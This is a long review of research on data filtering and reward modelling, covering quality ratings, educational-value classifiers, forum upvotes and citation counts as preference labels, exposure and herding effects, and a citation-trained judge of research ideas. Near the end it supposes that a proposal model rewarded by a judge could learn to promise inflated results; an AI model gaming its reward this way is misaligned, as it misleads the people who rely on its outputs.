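Li and colleagues treated the raters' majority view of each page as correct and used ROC-AUC to measure how well each filter separated good pages from bad ones. They compared this with the Core score (DCLM's average over 22 tests) of a 1.4-billion-parameter model trained on roughly the top 15% of pages by that filter. Several filters were fastText classifiers, which only count words and short phrases. These differed in details such as their examples of good text, and the best and worst of them for training both had an AUC of about 0.73. A language model prompted to say whether each page was helpful agreed with the raters much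 better, with an AUC of about 0.82, but its selection gave a Core score of only about 28.5, while several fastText classifiers gave more than 31.

These AUCs correspond to correlations of about 0.5 and 0.7 if quality and filter scores are jointly normal and the raters liked about half of the pages. That gap is too large to be due to chance. Noise in the ratings lowers every filter's agreement with the raters, but it doesn't explain why the filter that agreed best produced a worse training set. Results on individual tests were no clearer. Closer agreement with the raters was associated with slightly better results on StrategyQA, whose questions need several steps of reasoning, and slightly worse results on SQuAD, which asks for answers from a given passage.

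The volunteers' kind of judgement still has some value. In the project's main comparison of filters, the prompted model's selection scored 28.6, against 27.5 for no filter. But how closely a filter agreed with people was a poor guide to which of several reasonable filters would work best.

Li and colleagues suspect that people choose pages with too little variety. A rater judging a recipe sees only that page and can't know whether the crawl already contains ten thousand similar ones. Nobody has tested this explanation by training a model on pages that people chose, and 499 pages would be far too few to train on. AUC, the measure of agreement, may also be part of the problem, because two filters with the same AUC can disagree about most of the pages they keep.

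The raters knew about AI but not necessarily about the pages' subjects, and nobody asked them whether a page was true or well argued. The study therefore provides little evidence about whether a chemist's favourite chemistry pages would make good training data.

Another of the project's experiments comes somewhat closer, because it used reputable sources. Li and colleagues replaced a third of the web text in several corpora with a mixture of Wikipedia, books, scientific papers, code and answers from the Stack Exchange question-and-answer sites. This raised the Core score of C4, an older and more lightly filtered corpus, from 23.7 to 25.9, but lowered the score of DCLM's own corpus from 31.1 to 29.9. Passing the added sources through the same classifier first did not reverse the result. Wikipedia, books, papers and code, added one at a time, each gave a score between 30.0 and 31.5, compared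 with 31.7 for web text alone. Some of these drops are small enough to be chance. The researchers also say that they focused on language understanding and that their models are weaker at code and mathematics, where papers and code would probably help most.

A signal can also select pages that help a model without matching quality ratings. Perplexity measures how badly a language model predicts a text. *DataMan* (2025), which had a language model rate documents on several quality criteria, found that perplexity approximated all of them poorly. In DCLM's comparison, however, keeping the pages with low perplexity gave a Core score of 29.0, at least as good as the prompted model's 28.6. The two projects calculated perplexity with different models, so their results together are only suggestive.

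### Ratings of educational value

Asking people about educational value has given more encouraging results. Ali, Brack and colleagues (2025), in *Judging Quality Across Languages*, trained 15 annotators to score 511 documents from 0 to 5, using the instructions written for FineWeb-Edu. In an earlier pilot without training, some annotators had misunderstood the task. The researchers then chose the three language models whose rankings agreed best with the annotators' and trained a small classifier on each model's ratings.

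The researchers tested the resulting filter by training 2-billion-parameter models in 13 European languages. Compared with hand-written rules, the stricter version of the filter kept 16% less text and improved final test results by a relative 7.2%. A looser version kept 5% more text than the rules and still improved results by 4.6%. This shows that a filter chosen for its agreement with people can work well, but not that closer agreement makes a better filter, because the three classifiers ranked documents in nearly the same order (correlations above 0.87) and they were always used together.

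AlOtaibi, Alyahya and colleagues (2025), in *Tahakom LLM Guidelines and Recipes*, came closer to that comparison for Arabic. They trained three fastText classifiers and checked them against human labels on a balanced set of 52 documents. The best classifier matched 47 of the labels, and the others 34 and 28. But of the three, they used only the best to select data for training a language model, which raised average accuracy on ten tests from 34.03% to 34.29%. A filter for educational value, not checked against the labels, raised it to 34.70%. When they trained three models on different random samples from their final corpus, the standard deviation was 0.35 points, so the difference between the two filters could easily be due to chance.

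The evidence that selecting text by quality ratings works better than selecting it at random is firmer. *TBDFiltering* (2026) used the FineWeb-Edu instructions to rate text and trained models of several sizes on 172 billion tokens selected by those ratings. These models did significantly better on eight common tests than models trained on a random sample.

These filters respond to style as well as content. In *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?*, Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz (2026) had a language model rewrite 100,000 web documents in the style of Wikipedia while keeping the information the same. The average score from the FineWeb-Edu classifier rose from 1.19 to 1.49. Depending on the classifier, between 5% and 7% of the documents reached the usual cut-off of 3 only after rewriting.

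They also asked students to score 100 documents by the same instructions. The students' scores averaged 0.77 points lower than those of the language model whose ratings such classifiers learn from. The gap is probably smaller for ordinary pages, because these documents were among those whose scores had changed most with rewriting. A constant gap would not matter to a developer who keeps a fixed share of the crawl, since it leaves the ranking unchanged, but the effect of style does change the ranking. Favouring a style is a mistake in judging merit, but it may be harmless or even helpful in training, and other developers have deliberately rewritten web text in this style to improve it. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz trained no models, so their results can't show whether it helps or harms training.

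### Removing bad text

If classifiers worked by finding text like their good examples, choosing better examples would be the obvious way to improve them, and expert judgement would be valuable for that. Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues (2025), in *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold*, argue that they mostly work differently. An ideal classifier gives a document the score

score = p(good) / (p(good) + p(crawl))

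where p(good) is how common such documents are among the good examples and p(crawl) is how common they are in the crawl. Suppose recipes make up 10% of the good examples and 5% of the crawl, while explanations of physics make up 1% of the good examples and 0.1% of the crawl. Recipes score 0.67 and physics scores 0.91, although recipes are ten times as common among the good examples. A strict filter would keep the physics and drop the recipes. It selects what is rare in the crawl as much as what is typical of good text.

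The researchers trained 350-million-parameter models on filtered text, and the results matched this prediction. For most sets of good examples, stricter filtering kept improving the models' answers to school science questions. But past a certain point, it made the models worse at predicting the good examples themselves. With two of the sets, the models ended up worse at this than a model trained on unfiltered text.

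In another experiment, Nait Saada and colleagues used a classifier to select a fifth of the crawl, which was enough text to train on without repetition. A model trained on this set reached 50.1% accuracy. They then used the set as good examples for a second classifier and trained a model on the top 1% of pages it chose, which raised accuracy to 53.8%. Accuracy was higher with text that resembled the good examples less closely but differed more from the rest of the crawl. They conclude that filtering helps mainly by removing bad text. If so, experts may help more by identifying pages to exclude than by choosing the best ones, though the researchers did not test this with experts.

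### Choosing pages by their effect on tests

Developers can also skip judgements of merit and select directly for test results, as Mizrahi and colleagues did in *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025). They took practice questions from ten standard tests, ranked a sample of web documents by similarity to each question, and scored each document by its best rank. They then trained a small classifier to predict the high-ranking documents and used it to score the full crawl. To reach the same average on the ten tests, a model trained on DCLM's corpus needed 2.1 times as much computation as one trained on this selection, and a model trained on unfiltered text needed 4.7 times as much.

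The improvement came with some loss of broader abilities. When the researchers instead selected documents resembling questions from 39 other tests, the models still did at least as well as earlier methods on the original ten tests. They argue that nobody can rank a proof, a poem and a news article without saying what the ranking is for. They also argue that developers who keep adjusting their filters until scores rise are already selecting for the tests, just less openly. DCLM chose its examples of good documents through such a process.

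How strictly to filter also depends on the model. Mizrahi and colleagues estimate that keeping 3% of the text is best at one level of computation, and 30% is best with a thousand times more. Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026), in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, found that not filtering was best with enough computation. They took a random 670 million tokens of Common Crawl, applied five standard filters, and trained models of many sizes for as long as training kept improving them. From 330 million parameters upward, models trained on the unfiltered text eventually did better than those trained on filtered text. Even adding documents with their words in random order helped the larger models.

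Developers have little reason to act on this yet. DCLM's full pipeline left only about 14 million tokens of the sample, so its models were trained on the same text many times. For DCLM's whole crawl, Mohri and colleagues predict that unfiltered text would produce the better model only at about 10³⁰ operations, roughly 2,000 times their estimate for the largest training runs so far. But the result does mean that whether a page is useful can depend on the model being trained.

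*Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* (Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) defines the value of a change in the data as its effect on a chosen test, given what the model has already learned, the rest of the data and the training that remains. An excellent introduction to algebra may help early in training and add nothing later, while an advanced text may help only later. An expert's rating of either page would stay the same throughout, so no single correlation between ratings and usefulness can hold for all models.

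### What the tests leave out

Each study's answer also depends on what it counted as useful.

| Study | Measure of usefulness | What it would mostly miss |
|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | Average of 22 tests, mainly of language understanding, common sense and general knowledge | Programming and advanced mathematics |
| Ali and colleagues | Probability of the right answer on MMLU, HellaSwag (choosing how a passage continues) and ARC (school science), in 13 languages | Local knowledge absent from the English originals |
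| AlOtaibi and colleagues | Ten Arabic tests of knowledge, reasoning and understanding | Long answers and good writing |
| Nait Saada and colleagues | Mostly ARC-Easy, the simpler school science questions | Nearly everything outside school science |
| Mizrahi and colleagues | Ten tests, including MMLU, trivia and school science | Programming and long answers |
| Mohri and colleagues | How well the model predicts three collections of text | Whether the predicted text is true |

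An excellent page on medieval bookbinding won't noticeably raise any of these scores if no test question concerns bookbinding, even if experts are right to judge the page good. Low usefulness in these studies is therefore weak evidence against a page on a specialised subject, and stronger evidence against one on school science.

### Factual accuracy

Accuracy is the quality experts are best placed to judge, but links and web classifiers mostly fail to detect it. How much this failure harms a model depends partly on how common false statements are. Mohri and colleagues searched Common Crawl for documents containing keywords from MMLU questions in four subjects and had a language model judge whether each document supported or contradicted the correct answer. For medical genetics, an average of 2.8 documents per question supported it and 0.23 contradicted it. For world religions, the figures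 were 5.9 and zero. Most documents did neither. Supporting documents outnumbered contradicting ones by at least twelve to one in every subject, but these subjects have rare keywords and few popular myths. The ratio could be much worse for vaccines or diets.

Models can also learn the right answer from contradictory text. *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* (2026) points out that this is partly arithmetic. If half of the documents give the correct answer and the other half are split evenly among N wrong ones, a model that reproduces these frequencies gives the correct answer a probability of 0.5 and each wrong one 0.5/N. With four wrong answers, the correct one is four times as likely as any of them. A myth that everyone repeats in the same form doesn't have its probability split this way. The paper names consistent errors as a case where a model's preference for the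 truth may fail, and these are also the errors that popularity is most likely to spread.

A developer who tests a filter only with factual questions may miss the harm that false documents do to a model's decisions. *Misinformation Without Triggers* (Tian and Rizoiu, 2026) compared models trained on false documents with models trained on matching true ones. Each model answered direct questions about the facts and played a game in which the facts determined which card to choose. For some facts, models trained on the false documents still answered the direct questions correctly, but their choices in the game shifted towards the false answer. Further training on correct documents restored the facts but not the decisions that depended on them.

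## Upvotes as preference labels

Developers who turn votes into preference data only need the votes to show which of two answers to the same question is better. Forums contain millions of such pairs. Because the two answers share a topic and usually a page, developers avoid comparing unrelated pages, such as a gossip site and a page on surgery. But people still vote for many reasons, and they don't all see the same answers.

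### From votes to a reward model

Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021), in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, described an early version of the method at the AI company Anthropic. Their main source was Stack Exchange, whose sites include Stack Overflow, for programming questions. They gave each answer the score

score = log₂(1 + upvotes), rounded to the nearest whole number, plus 1 if the asker accepted the answer

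and gave −1 to answers with a negative vote count. For each question, they picked two answers with different scores and labelled the higher-scoring one as better. This produced 5.8 million training pairs.

| Upvotes | Score | Score if accepted |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 10 | 3 | 4 |
| 20 | 4 | 5 |
| 100 | 7 | 8 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 11 |

Because the score uses the logarithm of the votes, acceptance by the asker counts about as much as doubling the votes. An accepted answer with 10 votes ties with an unaccepted one that has 20, so the two never form a pair. Answers with 100 and 110 votes, whose order is mostly luck, are not paired either.

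The reward model reads a question with one answer and produces a number, r. Training adjusts the model to reduce

loss = ln(1 + e^(r(worse) − r(better)))

averaged over all pairs. If the better answer gets 1.5 and the worse one 0.5, the loss is 0.31. If the model has them the wrong way round, the loss is 1.31. The formula treats the difference between the two numbers as a prediction, so that a lead of 1 means a 73% chance that the first answer is the better one. The label itself records only which answer won, and a narrow win counts as much as a landslide.

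Askell and colleagues first trained models on pairs from Stack Exchange and Reddit, labelled by votes, and on pairs of Wikipedia pages from before and after someone removed vandalism. In a second stage, they trained the models further on smaller sets of human judgements, such as people's choices between two summaries. When the second stage used only 500 pairs, models with more than about a billion parameters did better if they had gone through the first stage.

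Two findings by Askell and colleagues suggest that vote rankings differ from the preferences the models learned afterwards. Models first trained only to predict the better text in each pair eventually did worse than models without this preparation. The preparation worked well only when the models also learned to imitate the better text, perhaps because the labels alone taught them superficial features such as length. It also worked better when the researchers replaced the ranking with a cruder task, labelling the better text "good" and the worse one "bad". This raised later accuracy by about five percentage points with 500 pairs and two points with 5,000. The researchers suspect that a model has to unlearn part of a detailed ranking when the new task ranks things differently.

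### Stack Exchange, Reddit and Quora

The largest published use of forum votes comes from Alibaba's Qwen team. *WorldPM* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) began by comparing three forums, training the same 7-billion-parameter model on 800,000 pairs of answers from each. In every pair, the answer with more net votes counted as better. The table shows how often each resulting reward model picked the right answer on four sets of tests, where guessing would score about 50%.

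| Source of votes | Choices of chatbot users | Questions with a correct answer | RewardBench | RM-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quora | 60.2% | 57.7% | 69.0% | 60.9% |
| Reddit | 55.1% | 59.4% | 77.0% | 60.7% |
| Stack Exchange | 62.8% | 62.1% | 84.4% | 72.5% |
| Its mathematics site only | 62.9% | 62.0% | 83.3% | 75.0% |

(RewardBench and RM-Bench each combine tests of chat, reasoning and safety.)

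Stack Exchange votes gave the best results on all four, and Reddit votes barely predicted which answers chatbot users prefer. Subject matter doesn't seem to explain the advantage, since votes on mathematics alone worked about as well as votes on everything. A more likely reason is that Stack Exchange asks people to vote for useful answers, while Reddit users also vote for jokes. But the forums differ in many other ways, including how carefully people write.

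Wang and colleagues then trained models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters on 15 million Stack Exchange pairs. More data steadily improved the models' ability to reject both answers with inserted factual errors and well-written answers that were incomplete or off topic. On questions with a correct answer, such as mathematics and programming problems, larger models improved on more of the tests than smaller ones. On tests of people's or AI systems' subjective preferences, neither more data nor larger models helped.

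The researchers attribute the last result partly to style. Some of the subjective tests favour long, elaborate answers, and the models became less sensitive to style as training went on. Another possible reason is that votes on technical answers contain little information about what people like in a chatbot. The models were still a useful starting point for training on human labels, as in 2021. Starting from them raised accuracy by more than five points on many tests, and the gains were largest when human labels were scarce. Wang and colleagues did not repeat the large experiment with Reddit or Quora, so it is unknown whether fifteen million pairs from either site would have helped as much.

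### Experts comparing answers

None of these tests measures whether a specialist would agree with the voters. For *A Critical Evaluation of Evaluations for Long-form Question Answering*, Xu, Song and colleagues (2023) asked freelancers with a degree and work experience in one of seven fields to compare pairs of answers from the Reddit forums "Explain Like I'm Five" and AskHistorians. In each pair, one answer had many upvotes and the other had fewer.

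Averaged over the fields, the experts preferred the answer with more upvotes 62.4% of the time. The figure was 80% in history, 77% in biology, 70% in chemistry, 60% in economics and law, 50% in physics and 40% in computing. The differences between fields mean very little, because history had only five pairs of this kind and the other fields had ten each. The result for law comes from one person's choices on ten questions. Even the overall figure is uncertain, with a plausible range of about 50% to 74%.

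Experts also disagree with each other, which limits how closely votes can match their choices. In the four fields with more than one expert, the experts chose the same answer in an estimated 70% to 82% of pairs, assuming that each answer in a pair was roughly equally likely to win. They therefore agreed with each other more often than the votes agreed with them. If two experts agree 75% of the time and their errors are independent, correcting for those errors would raise the votes' 62% to about 68%.

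Agreement can be much lower when all the answers are competent. In *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (2026), experts ranked long AI-written research reports by personal preference and agreed with one another only 55% of the time. We shouldn't expect any signal to match a single expert's preferences closely on such texts.

Xu and colleagues also compared the reasons that experts and ordinary paid annotators gave for their choices, though on different sets of questions. Of 50 explanations from each group, 36 from experts and 20 from annotators mentioned factual accuracy. One expert, for example, rejected a medical answer because blood thinners do not break up clots. The annotators more often chose an answer for being short or specific, which anyone can judge. Forum voters are probably a mixture of the two groups, in proportions that depend on the forum. Experts and annotators gave ease of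 understanding as a deciding reason equally often, so voters who prefer clear writing are not necessarily making a mistake.

### Insecure code on Stack Overflow

Researchers can check votes on code against a firmer standard than an expert's preference, such as whether the code is secure. For *How Reliable is the Crowdsourced Knowledge of Security Implementation?* (2019), researchers examined 1,429 Stack Overflow answers containing Java code for tasks such as encryption. They read the code and classified 45% of the answers as insecure, for example because the code used a broken encryption method. Among answers with code for setting up secure connections, 355 were insecure and 150 were secure.

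Insecure answers had an average score of 14, compared with 5 for secure ones, but a few very popular answers can produce such a gap. A test that compares ranks instead of averages found no difference (p = 0.97). With samples of this size, that means a random secure answer outscores a random insecure one between about 47% and 53% of the time, so votes were essentially useless for telling the two apart. Acceptance by the asker was no better, since askers had accepted 38% of the secure answers and 37% of the insecure ones.

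The researchers suggest that people upvote whatever makes the error message go away. A common answer to a failed secure connection was to turn off the check that the other computer is genuine. The program then runs, but an attacker can intercept its traffic. The largest group of near-identical insecure snippets had 32 copies, and for 25 of them neither the answer nor its comments mentioned the danger.

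Some of these votes were reasonable when people cast them. Several of the oldest answers recommended methods that experts did not find to be broken until 2011 or 2012, and the old upvotes still count today. An answer can also improve after people vote for it. *Stack Overflow Meets Replication* (Jallow and Bugiel, 2025) describes a snippet with three security flaws that stayed unchanged from 2013 until at least the end of 2018. A revision had fixed two of the flaws by July 2020, and votes for the original version now count towards the improved one.

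Jallow and Bugiel also repeated six earlier studies of code on the site with newer data, and four gave significantly different results. The 2019 study was not among the six, but the two that held up were the closest to it in subject, the misuse of encryption in Java, which is mildly reassuring. Voters may also notice security when somebody points it out. *Stack Overflow Considered Harmful?* (2017) found that, among insecure answers whose code had ended up in Android apps, those with a security warning had significantly higher scores than those without one. This is awkward for a developer, because an answer can then get a better label for its warning while its code stays insecure.

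### Exposure and herding

An answer can collect votes only from people who see it. Stoddard (2015), in *Popularity and Quality in Social News Aggregators*, measured this effect on Hacker News, a site where programmers share and vote on links. He selected articles that entered the main ranking within half an hour of submission with exactly three votes. Whether such an article appeared on the first page or a later one depended on what else people had submitted at the time. Articles that started on the first page ended with a median of 35 votes, compared with 5 for those that started on the second page and 4 for the third.

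Reddit shows similar effects. *The anatomy of Reddit* (2018), a review of research on the site, cites Eric Gilbert's finding that users overlooked 52% of the most popular links the first time they were posted. The same link could therefore have been labeled "worse" in one comparison and "better" in another.

Earlier votes can also change how people judge what they see. Lev Muchnik, Sinan Aral and Sean Taylor tested this in a randomised experiment on a news site similar to Reddit, reported in 2013 and summarised in *A Cultural Evolution Approach to Digital Media*. They gave each of more than 100,000 new comments an extra upvote, a downvote or no vote. The extra upvote made the next viewer 32% more likely to vote the comment up and raised its final score by 25% on average. The downvote led to more downvotes, but other users offset them with upvotes, and the final score did not change significantly.

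A 25% increase is about a third of a step on Askell and colleagues' scale, so rounding would often hide it. The effect matters most when two answers have similar vote counts, and a developer can leave out such pairs. For example, *Axiomatic Preference Modeling for Longform Question Answering* (Rosset, Zheng and colleagues, 2023) kept only questions with at least one pair in which the better answer had 30% more votes.

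The Stanford Human Preferences data, a large public set of Reddit comment pairs, also accounts for timing by including a pair only if the comment with the higher score is the newer of the two. An older comment may be ahead just because it has been visible for longer. The data also gives the ratio of the two scores, so developers can keep only the clearest preferences. Even with the timing rule, a comment that happens to get a few quick votes can still rise to the top of the page and stay there. The rule also discards every pair in which the earlier comment scored higher because it was better.

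Wording also affects votes. *The Language of Approval* (Goyal, Lambert and Chandrasekharan, 2026) analysed 11 million Reddit posts, adjusting for the author's reputation, the time of posting and the community. Posts that were one standard deviation more readable had about 40% higher odds of a high score. Toxic language lowered the odds by about 5%, and tentative language lowered them too. Newcomers had about 6% lower odds than established users. The researchers interpret these as causal effects, which requires that nothing they left out influenced both the wording and the votes. The study covered posts rather than answers, but if answers follow the same pattern, a reward model trained on votes would learn to score confident answers above tentative ones, even where doubt is justified.

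Exposure effects can pass into AI products even without a reward model. Goyal, Wang and Chandrasekharan (2026), in *The Wisdom of the Loudest*, sent 10,000 questions to Reddit Answers, which uses AI to summarise Reddit discussions, and repeated each question three times. The system strongly favoured quoting comments that were already prominent. It also tended to pick formal, directive comments over accounts of personal experience.

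### Votes after allowing for exposure

Stoddard set out to measure how badly exposure distorts the results of voting and found less distortion than expected. He recorded the votes and position of articles every ten minutes on Hacker News and five Reddit forums over about two weeks in 2014. His model predicts the votes an article receives in ten minutes as

expected votes = exp(position + quality + age + displayed score)

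where each term is an effect estimated from the data. The same article appears in several positions during its life, which lets the model separate the effect of position from the appeal of the article. "Quality" here means how many votes an article would get if everyone saw all articles equally often.

To check the method, he applied it to MusicLab, an experiment in which people downloaded unknown songs from lists sorted by popularity. From those downloads, the model estimated fairly accurately how popular the songs were with another group, who saw them in random order without download counts.

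| Forum | Correlation between final score and estimated quality |
|---|---|
| Hacker News | 0.80 |
| r/todayilearned | 0.75 |
| r/videos | 0.63 |
| r/pics | 0.63 |
| r/news | 0.59 |
| r/worldnews | 0.54 |

At these correlations, the higher-scoring of two articles would be the more appealing one 68% to 80% of the time. Very few mediocre articles became hits. The figures are probably somewhat too high, because the quality estimates come from the same votes as the scores, so a lucky burst of votes raises both. Stoddard also had to leave out articles that disappeared without attracting attention. Only about 1,500 of the 5,000 articles submitted to Hacker News reached the main ranking, and some of the other 3,500 may have been excellent. Most importantly, the method estimates what voters would like if they saw every article, which is still a form of popularity and might not match an expert's choice.

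A study of Reddit images seems at first to contradict these results. In the online game behind *GuessTheKarma* (2018), players saw two images from the same Reddit forum and said which they preferred. Resnick, Kong and colleagues (2021), in *Principled Evaluation with Human Labels*, reanalysed the answers to find out how many people one would have to ask to learn as much as the Reddit votes reveal. The answer was 2.39. Most of the images had hundreds or thousands of votes, yet those votes told less about a player's preference than a poll of three people. (A cruder way of combining the poll's answers, which becomes far too confident after one or two replies, would need 11 people.)

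Players preferred the image with more votes only about 57.5% of the time. But this compares votes with one person's taste, and tastes in pictures vary a lot. If the share of players who prefer the first image in a pair follows a beta distribution, a common model for proportions, then the two published figures imply that even someone who knew the majority's preference for every pair would correctly predict a single player's choice only about 63% of the time. They also imply a correlation of about 0.6 between Reddit votes and an image's average appeal, close to Stoddard's 0.63 for r/pics. Votes therefore measure what a forum's users like on average moderately well but very inefficiently, since a small random poll would do as well.

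### Adding principles to votes

Even perfectly fair votes would provide few examples of off-topic answers, because nearly every answer on a forum at least tries to address the question. Rosset and colleagues at Microsoft showed the possible effects with a votes-only model of 220 million parameters, trained on pairs from Stack Exchange. The model gave low scores to some ChatGPT answers that people rated highly, and it often ranked answers to other questions above answers to the one asked.

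They then added pairs designed to teach principles they call axioms. For relevance, any answer to the question ranks above an answer to a related question. For truthfulness, a ChatGPT answer ranks above a version in which ChatGPT has replaced the facts with believable errors. Other pairs rank answers written with relevant search results above those written with irrelevant results or none. The last kind ranks a combination of the two most popular answers above a less popular one. The researchers checked the constructed pairs with human judges and dropped any type for which the judges chose the intended answer less than 70% of the time.

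In the main test, the model ranked about four real answers among about 40 answers to related questions. The table's first two columns show a score that would be 100 if the right answer always came first and 50 if it always came second. The last column shows how often the model agreed with human choices between two answers in WebGPT, a separate data set.

| Ranking method | Stack Exchange | Explain Like I'm Five | WebGPT |
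|---|---|---|---|
| Length of the answer | 15.0 | 6.2 | 56.7% |
| Votes only | 31.2 | 11.1 | 51.1% |
| Votes and relevance | 64.3 | 54.5 | 55.7% |
| Votes and all five principles | 64.6 | 53.6 | 58.1% |

Adding relevance doubled the score on Stack Exchange and raised it fivefold on the Reddit forum. Some of this improvement was bound to happen, because the added training pairs closely resemble the test. WebGPT is a fairer check. The votes-only model did hardly better than guessing on it, and worse than choosing the longer answer. Adding the principles raised the score to 58.1%.

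A larger model does not automatically fix the problem. A 7-billion-parameter reward model that other developers had trained on Stack Exchange scored only 26.8 in the main test. However, *WorldPM* got steadily better at rejecting off-topic answers as its vote data grew to 15 million pairs. Adding principles may therefore substitute for very large amounts of vote data, but the projects used different tests, so neither comparison settles this. Rosset and colleagues also did not use their reward models to train a language model, so they could not check whether the principles improve its answers.

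### Community votes, gatekeepers and prizes

*Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* (Spangher, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compares votes with two other ways in which communities reward good work. Its data set, CreativePreferences, contains 2.8 million texts from seven fields, including mathematics, programming, law, journalism and fiction. It records community votes (such as upvotes on stories), decisions by gatekeepers (such as editors, or people who accept an answer to their question) and selections by experts (such as prizes).

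The researchers asked how much of each kind of preference anyone can put into words. For every task, they trained one model directly on the texts and their outcomes. They gave a second model only the texts' scores on written criteria, such as "every inference warranted", which a language model or a short program had applied. They then calculated

share in words = (AUC of the criteria model − 0.5) / (AUC of the full model − 0.5)

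For upvotes on stories in Reddit's r/WritingPrompts, the full model had an AUC of 0.792 and the criteria model 0.665. Written criteria therefore captured 57% (0.165/0.292) of the full model's improvement over chance. They captured all of it for experts' lists of the best stories. The differences were similar but much smaller for academic papers, where the criteria captured 64% for prizes, 61% for acceptance and 58% for citations. Across the tasks, written criteria captured the most for expert selections and the least for community votes. The unexplained part also tended to be larger when more people took part in each decision.

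This matters because many developers now train models with written criteria instead of preference data. For a model meant to write stories that Reddit users like, a list of criteria will miss much of what those users respond to, and a reward model trained on the votes will capture more of it. That may or may not be desirable. When two people read texts that the full model rated much higher than the criteria did, they often noticed clear writing, a twist or a new idea. Spangher and colleagues removed dozens of misleading clues, such as the time of posting. But the effects of herding and exposure are hard to remove completely, and a model that learns directly from votes can learn those too.

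The comparison gives some hints about what voters and experts each reward, but it does not test whether they choose the same texts. On the mathematics site, automatic checks of correctness barely predicted which answer the asker accepted (AUC of 0.55 at most), while criteria about clear and complete argument did better (about 0.65). Askers may care more about explanation than correctness. It is also possible that most of the answers were correct and differed mainly in explanation, or that the checks were poor. For academic papers, the criteria that predicted citations and those that predicted prizes had a rank correlation of only 0.47, so reward models trained separately on citations and prizes would probably favour different papers.

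## Citation counts as preference labels

A developer can pair two papers on the same subject and label the more cited one "better", much as upvotes can be used to rank two answers to the same question. A model trained on many such pairs may learn to judge new research before anyone has cited it. Tong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, trained such a model and then used it to reward a second model for proposing research ideas.

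### Training the judge

Tong and colleagues started with 2.1 million papers published on the preprint server arXiv by the end of 2024. They paired papers from the same narrow subject category and about the same date, and kept a pair if the citation counts differed by at least 8 and by at least 30% of the higher count. A paper with 100 citations could be paired with a less-cited paper only if that paper had 70 or fewer. This gave 720,341 pairs, of which 83% are in physics, 10% in computer science and 4% in mathematics. The rest are in economics, statistics, engineering, quantitative biology and quantitative finance.

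The judge is a language model. It reads both titles, abstracts and dates, writes out some reasoning, and names the paper it expects to have more citations. During training it answers each question eight times. A right answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, and each answer then gets an

advantage = (its reward − the average reward of the eight) / the standard deviation of the eight

If six answers are right, each right answer has an advantage of 0.58 and each wrong answer has an advantage of −1.73. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely.

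To test the judge, the researchers showed it every pair in both orders and counted a pair as correct only if the judge was right both times. Random guessing scores 25% under this rule, and always choosing the first paper scores zero. The table gives results for their best judge, which has 30 billion parameters.

| Test pairs | Meaning of "better" | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
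| Held-out papers up to 2024 | More citations | 69.7% | 82.7% |
| Papers from 2025 | More citations | 71.7% | 83.1% |
| Biology preprints | More citations | 65.0% | 70.6% |
| ICLR submissions | Higher review score | 76.8% | 88.5% |
| Papers with attention scores | More online attention | 78.1% | 86.3% |

OpenAI's GPT-5.4, with no training on these pairs, scored 81.6% on the first test, so citation training brought a fairly small open model level with a leading commercial one. The strict scoring makes some of the gains look larger than they are. The smallest model rose from 5.3% to 61.9%, and since 5.3% is far below what guessing would score, much of that gain must have come from learning to give the same answer in both orders.

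The main test is also easier than an ordinary comparison, because the two papers in each pair differ by at least 32 citations and by at least half of the higher count. When Hoepner and colleagues trained a much simpler model to compare accepted ICLR papers without such a gap, it picked the more cited paper 65% of the time.

### Ideas rated by other models

The second model reads the title and abstract of a highly cited paper from 2025 and proposes a follow-up study, also as a title and abstract. In training, it writes eight proposals for each paper. A 4-billion-parameter version of the judge compares each proposal with the other seven, and the proposal's reward is the share of these comparisons it wins.

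To evaluate the result, Tong and colleagues had three other language models vote on whether the trained or the untrained model's idea would be cited more. The trained model's idea won 81.5% of the time. No scientist rated the ideas for this test, and nobody carried them out.

The three voters answered the same question as the judge, so they may share its weaknesses. Their majority vote matched the real citation counts in 84.4% of pairs of published papers, but researchers had to obtain the results in those papers' abstracts, whereas they can promise any result in a proposal. Hoepner and colleagues found that phrases about impressive results, such as "sub to superhuman performance", consistently raised their models' predictions. A model rewarded by a judge with the same tendency could learn to promise more impressive results.

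Most of the win rate did not depend on citation training. When Tong and colleagues used the untrained judge to give the rewards, the resulting ideas still won 73.0% of the time. Citation training therefore added 8.5 of the 31.5 percentage points above 50%. For follow-ups to papers from later in 2025, it added 12.5 of 33 points.

### Why the judge predicts review scores

Citations and review scores barely correlate among accepted papers. A judge trained only on citations still picked the paper with the higher review score 88.5% of the time, mainly because of how Tong and colleagues chose the pairs of papers.

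They took ICLR submissions from 2017 to 2026, including rejected ones. Within each year, they removed the half of papers with the least confident reviewers and the half whose reviewers disagreed most. They then kept only the tenth with the highest average score and the tenth with the lowest, and paired papers from the upper half of this set with papers from the lower half. The median gap in the 611 pairs is 6.1 points on a ten-point scale, so a typical pair contrasts a paper that reviewers agreed was excellent with one they agreed was very poor.

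The relevant correlation is therefore the one across all submissions, which Tran and colleagues put at 0.46, and the wide gap makes even a moderate correlation look strong. Suppose that review scores and citations are jointly normal with correlation r, and that two papers' review scores are D standard deviations apart. The paper with the better reviews then also has more citations with probability

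Φ(r × D / √(2 × (1 − r²)))

where Φ(z) is the share of a bell curve that lies below z standard deviations. Papers drawn from the top and bottom tenths are 3.5 standard deviations apart on average.

| Correlation | Any two submissions | Top tenth against bottom tenth | Five standard deviations apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.17, as among accepted posters | 55% | 67% | 73% |
| 0.30, the estimate without the visibility that acceptance brings | 60% | 78% | 87% |
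| 0.46, as among all submissions | 65% | 90% | 97% |

The last column is there because the real pairs are even further apart than the top and bottom tenths of a bell curve. Papers whose reviewers disagree tend to have average scores near the middle, so removing them leaves more extreme averages. Figures from Huang and Zhou imply a standard deviation of about 1.15 points for ICLR 2025, so a gap of 6.1 points would be more than five standard deviations. Other years used different rating scales, and for some of them the gap may be fewer standard deviations.

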